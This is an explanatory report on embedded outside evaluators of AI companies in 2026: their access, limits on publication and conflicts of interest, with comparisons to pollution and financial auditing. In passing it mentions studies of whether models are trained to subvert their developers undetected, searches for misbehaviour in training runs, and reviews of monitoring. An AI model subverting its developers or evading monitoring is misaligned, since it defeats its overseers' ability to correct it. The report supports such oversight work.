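An embedded evaluator works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed the idea in September 2026 and wanted the evaluators to verify safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish, Reuters reported in October. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV.

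On 15 October Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can tell the public if it thinks a redaction is unjustified.

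The ban on model architecture could matter more than it seems, because the new technique in OpenAI's Astra, which reportedly left less of the model's reasoning visible, is a valuable secret that also affects safety. Someone familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that this overlap between commercial secrets and safety was a main cause of disputes between evaluators and companies.

METR has the highest of three levels of access at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the part on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public.

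Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have no shares in the company they assess, and promises that METR will publish its results. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the US practice of placing permanent examiners inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is fair for access but not for authority. Bank examiners work for the government, and banks can't choose or remove them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could decide not to renew the arrangement.

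OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it offered them access, depending on the task, to unreleased models, source code, training data and discussions with its researchers. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice if they did. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make them safer.

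METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second study, which will examine OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet settled its scope.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can talk only to certain employees and have no access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October made similar criticisms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen evaluators negotiating over small improvements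 in access and asked colleagues why those negotiations were happening at all, given what Altman had promised.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. That is a good rule, and it would also suit a company's review of its own researchers' publications. Apollo's terms are weak on what OpenAI's employees tell it, because Apollo can't publish that information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

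Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring system for a week to meet a deadline. If the gap appears in the logs, Apollo can report it. Otherwise, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say only that it asked for confirmation and didn't get it. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken employees, but it also lets the company keep some damaging testimony out of the report.

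The agreements of 2026 differ so much that the word "embedded" tells readers very little about an evaluator's independence.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can see | What the company can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Two versions of the model, and its full written reasoning | Require its own approval before publication |
| METR at OpenAI, August (Hugging Face attack) | About 1,300 transcripts during six days on site | Redact non-public information, apart from the scope and terms |
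| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Require its own approval before publication |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Redact confidential information and refuse to confirm what employees said |
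| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Selected models and alignment tests | Keep results about internal-only models private |

METR doesn't take payment for any of this work, but other evaluators may. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) set out the company's approach to outside assessments a year before these agreements. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised the policy, OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to favourable results. This prevents the most direct kind of pressure, but evaluators may still worry that a harsh report will lose them the next contract.

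Goodfire may have had an even larger financial interest. Mowshowitz writes that, according to The Information, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the idea down. If the report is right, Goodfire gave up a lot of money to stay a separate company. But an evaluator has a reason to please a client that might buy it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose results the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Industrial plants there had to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

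Under this system, auditors often reported that a plant's pollution was just below the legal limit when it was really higher. An auditor who reported the true figure risked losing the client to a more obliging competitor.

The researchers changed the system for a randomly chosen group of plants, assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. The auditors in this group reported far fewer false passes, and the plants responded by polluting less. The drop in pollution matters most, because an honest report does little good if the company doesn't change its behaviour.

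Repeating even a small share of an auditor's measurements can deter false reports. If inspectors repeated one reading in five, chosen at random, an auditor who invented ten readings would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of the ten was repeated. This deters the auditor only if he would lose something by being caught.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. It does show that paying auditors centrally, together with the other changes, improved their reports without the need to find more honest auditors. Good intentions would probably not have been enough for the plants' own auditors, since an honest one could easily lose work.

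Assigning evaluators at random would be harder in AI safety than in pollution auditing. A pollution auditor measures a known substance against a legal limit, whereas an AI evaluator often has to invent the test and decide what counts as failure. Random assignment also needs many competent evaluators, and the best-known evaluation organisation has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Once there are enough evaluators, it might be possible to assign them at random within a speciality, such as biosecurity. Developers would object to showing their secrets to an organisation they hadn't chosen, though a government could set the same confidentiality rules for every evaluator.

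Central payment would be easier to introduce. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that hires evaluators, which is close to the pooled funding Anthropic says it wants in the long term. A regulator could also send a second team to repeat some of the first team's tests on the same version of the model, which would at least catch errors and selective reporting in those tests.

Waymo has also commissioned third-party audits, and it chooses the auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. These audits can still provide useful evidence, particularly if the auditor publishes what it examined and which standard it used. But they deserve less weight than the crash study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which paid for its own research and chose its own method.

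### What financial auditors have to do

Companies listed on US stock exchanges choose and pay their financial auditors, so this system has the same basic weakness as the old one in Gujarat. Lawmakers have tried to limit this weakness with detailed rules, many of them in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

An auditor can't own shares in a client. It also can't sell the client certain other services, such as bookkeeping, because it would then be checking its own work. The partner in charge of the audit has to hand over to a colleague after five years, which limits how close the relationship can become. A committee of the company's outside directors hires the auditor, so the managers who prepared the accounts don't choose who checks them. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors.

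METR refuses payment, which is stricter than any of these rules, and Anthropic bans evaluators from owning shares, as one of the rules does. But both organisations chose their standards themselves and can change them. Goodfire's independence would also be in question under the rules on consulting, because it will help OpenAI improve its models while taking part in a programme of independent assessment.

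Financial auditors also have more power to demand records. An auditor who doesn't get enough evidence can refuse to give an opinion, and a listed company without a proper audit soon faces trouble from regulators and investors. METR can use its report to complain about poor access, but the developer can usually release its model anyway.

### The new rules for AI evaluators

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed that the government license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

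In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills based partly on this idea. SB 813 creates a framework for verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bills. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would introduce verification organisations nationally. Fathom helped draft part of it. OpenAI says it prefers a federal requirement.

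A licensed evaluator could lose its licence for approving a dangerous model. But if the company can still choose any licensed evaluator and pays it directly, the evaluator could also lose business by failing the model. Auditors in Gujarat were in roughly this position. A public registry helps less, since it only lets people see who the auditors are. Neither measure makes auditors independent unless the rules also cover how companies choose and pay for audits.

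The White House accord that technology companies signed in September is voluntary and one page long. It leaves each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called it "morally binding". OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its November agreements, so it may already have had some effect. But a company could hire an auditor on restrictive terms and still claim to have followed the accord.

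### Comparing the checkers

Each kind of checker gets a different result on the six questions about a study's independence. The table uses Faculty's work for Anthropic as the example of a paid auditor and groups CAISI with UK AISI. METR and the government institutes do best on the question of payment. But every checker depends on the company for access to unreleased models, so a law guaranteeing access would help all the outside checkers.

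| Question | In-house team | METR | Paid auditor | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | The company | METR and the company negotiate it | The company and the auditor, by contract | The institute, within a voluntary agreement |
| Who pays? | The company | Donors, though companies provide free use of their models | The company | Taxpayers |
| Who controls data and access? | The company, but the team sees more than most outsiders | The company | The company | The company, unless the law requires access |
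| Who can edit or block publication? | The company | It varies, from full company approval to narrow redactions | It depends on the contract | The government, within the terms of its agreement |
| What jobs, shares or personal ties exist? | Salaries and often shares | A need for good relations with companies, and disputed links to donors with Anthropic shares | Hope of further contracts | Political pressure to support a national industry |
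| Can an outsider repeat the work? | Rarely, unless the company shares the model and the tests | Yes for open-weight models, but otherwise only with similar access | Rarely, without the same access | Only with similar access |
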